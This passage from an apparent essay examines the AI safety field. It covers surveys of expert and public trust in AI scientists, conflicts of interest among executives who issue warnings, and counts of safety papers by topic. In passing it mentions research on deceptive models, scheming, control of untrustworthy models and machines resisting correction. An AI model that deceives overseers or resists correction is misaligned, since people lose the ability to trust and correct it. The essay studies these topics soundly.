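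AI experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave them safety arguments to read and found only a slight rise in concern, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell best. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which suggests that most are not worried about such a threat. Public warnings may therefore have helped the field more with governments than with other AI researchers.

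None of these studies measured whether a warning makes people trust the person who gives it. The best survey of trust is *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), in which American adults rated three groups of scientists from 1 to 5.

| Rating | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
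| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences (higher is better) | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Overall gap between liberals and conservatives | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

AI scientists scored about as badly in 2024 as in 2025, but nobody asked these questions about them before the 2023 statement, so the survey can't show whether the statement reduced trust in them. The questions also didn't separate people who build AI from people who warn about it. Someone who believes the warnings has good reason to rate AI scientists as a group poorly on unintended consequences, so a convincing warning could lower this score without reducing trust in the person who gave it.

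The political gap over AI is small, an advantage that climate scientists in the United States have lost. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 also found that AI was not a polarised subject, although 48.6 per cent thought it very or extremely risky for society. A poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, but that the people Americans did trust included researchers at universities and non-profits. This suggests that safety researchers can leave a university without losing the public's trust.

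Some of the 2023 signatories ran the companies building the technology, a conflict of interest that Carl Sagan did not have. Transformer describes the resulting suspicion as one of "safety-washing", in which executives warn of catastrophe and then argue that they must build powerful AI before someone less careful does. Listeners who think a warning helps sell the product will learn little from it. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in 2026 gave up a job, which makes a sales motive much less plausible and may be why senators took notice.

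### What the new researchers work on

AI safety's founding concern was that people might lose control of very capable machines. For Silva's count, a model assigned each of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 to one main topic. The count shows that little of the growth at the main conferences went directly to the problem of losing control.

| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
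| Red-teaming (attacking models to find faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (theory of how goal-seeking systems behave) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 172 | 7.9% |

Only two papers were mainly about control, meaning ways to limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do. A more generous count also includes papers on scalable oversight, agent foundations, monitoring and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, for a total of 199, or about 9 per cent.

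Even this count probably understates work on loss of control, because an interpretability study meant to help catch deceptive models counts only as interpretability. Silva also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where groups such as Apollo and METR often publish. The model had only titles and abstracts to work from. The count is therefore good evidence of what the main conferences publish, but weaker evidence of what the whole field does.

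Silva's own complaint is that the field ignores harms to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named a Black community. That result partly follows from the definitions, which put most work on social bias in the ethics category, but Silva also found that only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups. About 94 per cent relied on automated scores, while fewer than 1 per cent used evidence from systems in use. Mainstream safety researchers therefore neglect much of what both camps worry about. They favour what they can measure on a model without studying it in use, which looks like problem drift.

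Strauss and colleagues found a similar narrowing in company research, which focused increasingly on training and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers, and 6 per cent of the universities', dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Strauss and colleagues run a project that campaigns for more disclosure, so they have an interest in finding such gaps. From MIRI's point of view, a company that concentrates on alignment before release is at least working on something close to the right problem.

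*AI Safety for Everyone* argues for a broad view of AI safety. It reviewed 383 papers published up to November 2023 and sorted them into eight categories. The largest dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes machines resisting correction. The search terms included "robust", which favoured the largest category, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on the exact proportions. The paper says that treating safety as a project about extinction puts off capable researchers who don't share that fear, misleads the public about the field and makes sceptics resist useful precautions. On this view, AI safety continues the work that made aircraft and medicines safer, and the founders of the modern movement joined that work late.

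The division between AI safety and AI ethics may be somewhat weaker than it looks. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two. But by its keyword count, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had done some work in both.

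The broad view is persuasive about recruitment, because probably few of the people who wrote those 1,282 papers in 2025 would have joined a field that required them to fear extinction. Some of their methods may also help to control more capable systems, and the number of papers on the original problem can grow even as their share shrinks. But since July 2026 it has been harder to argue that loss of control is too speculative for ordinary research. Silva's figures end in 2025, so they can't show whether the attack on Hugging Face has drawn more researchers to the subject.
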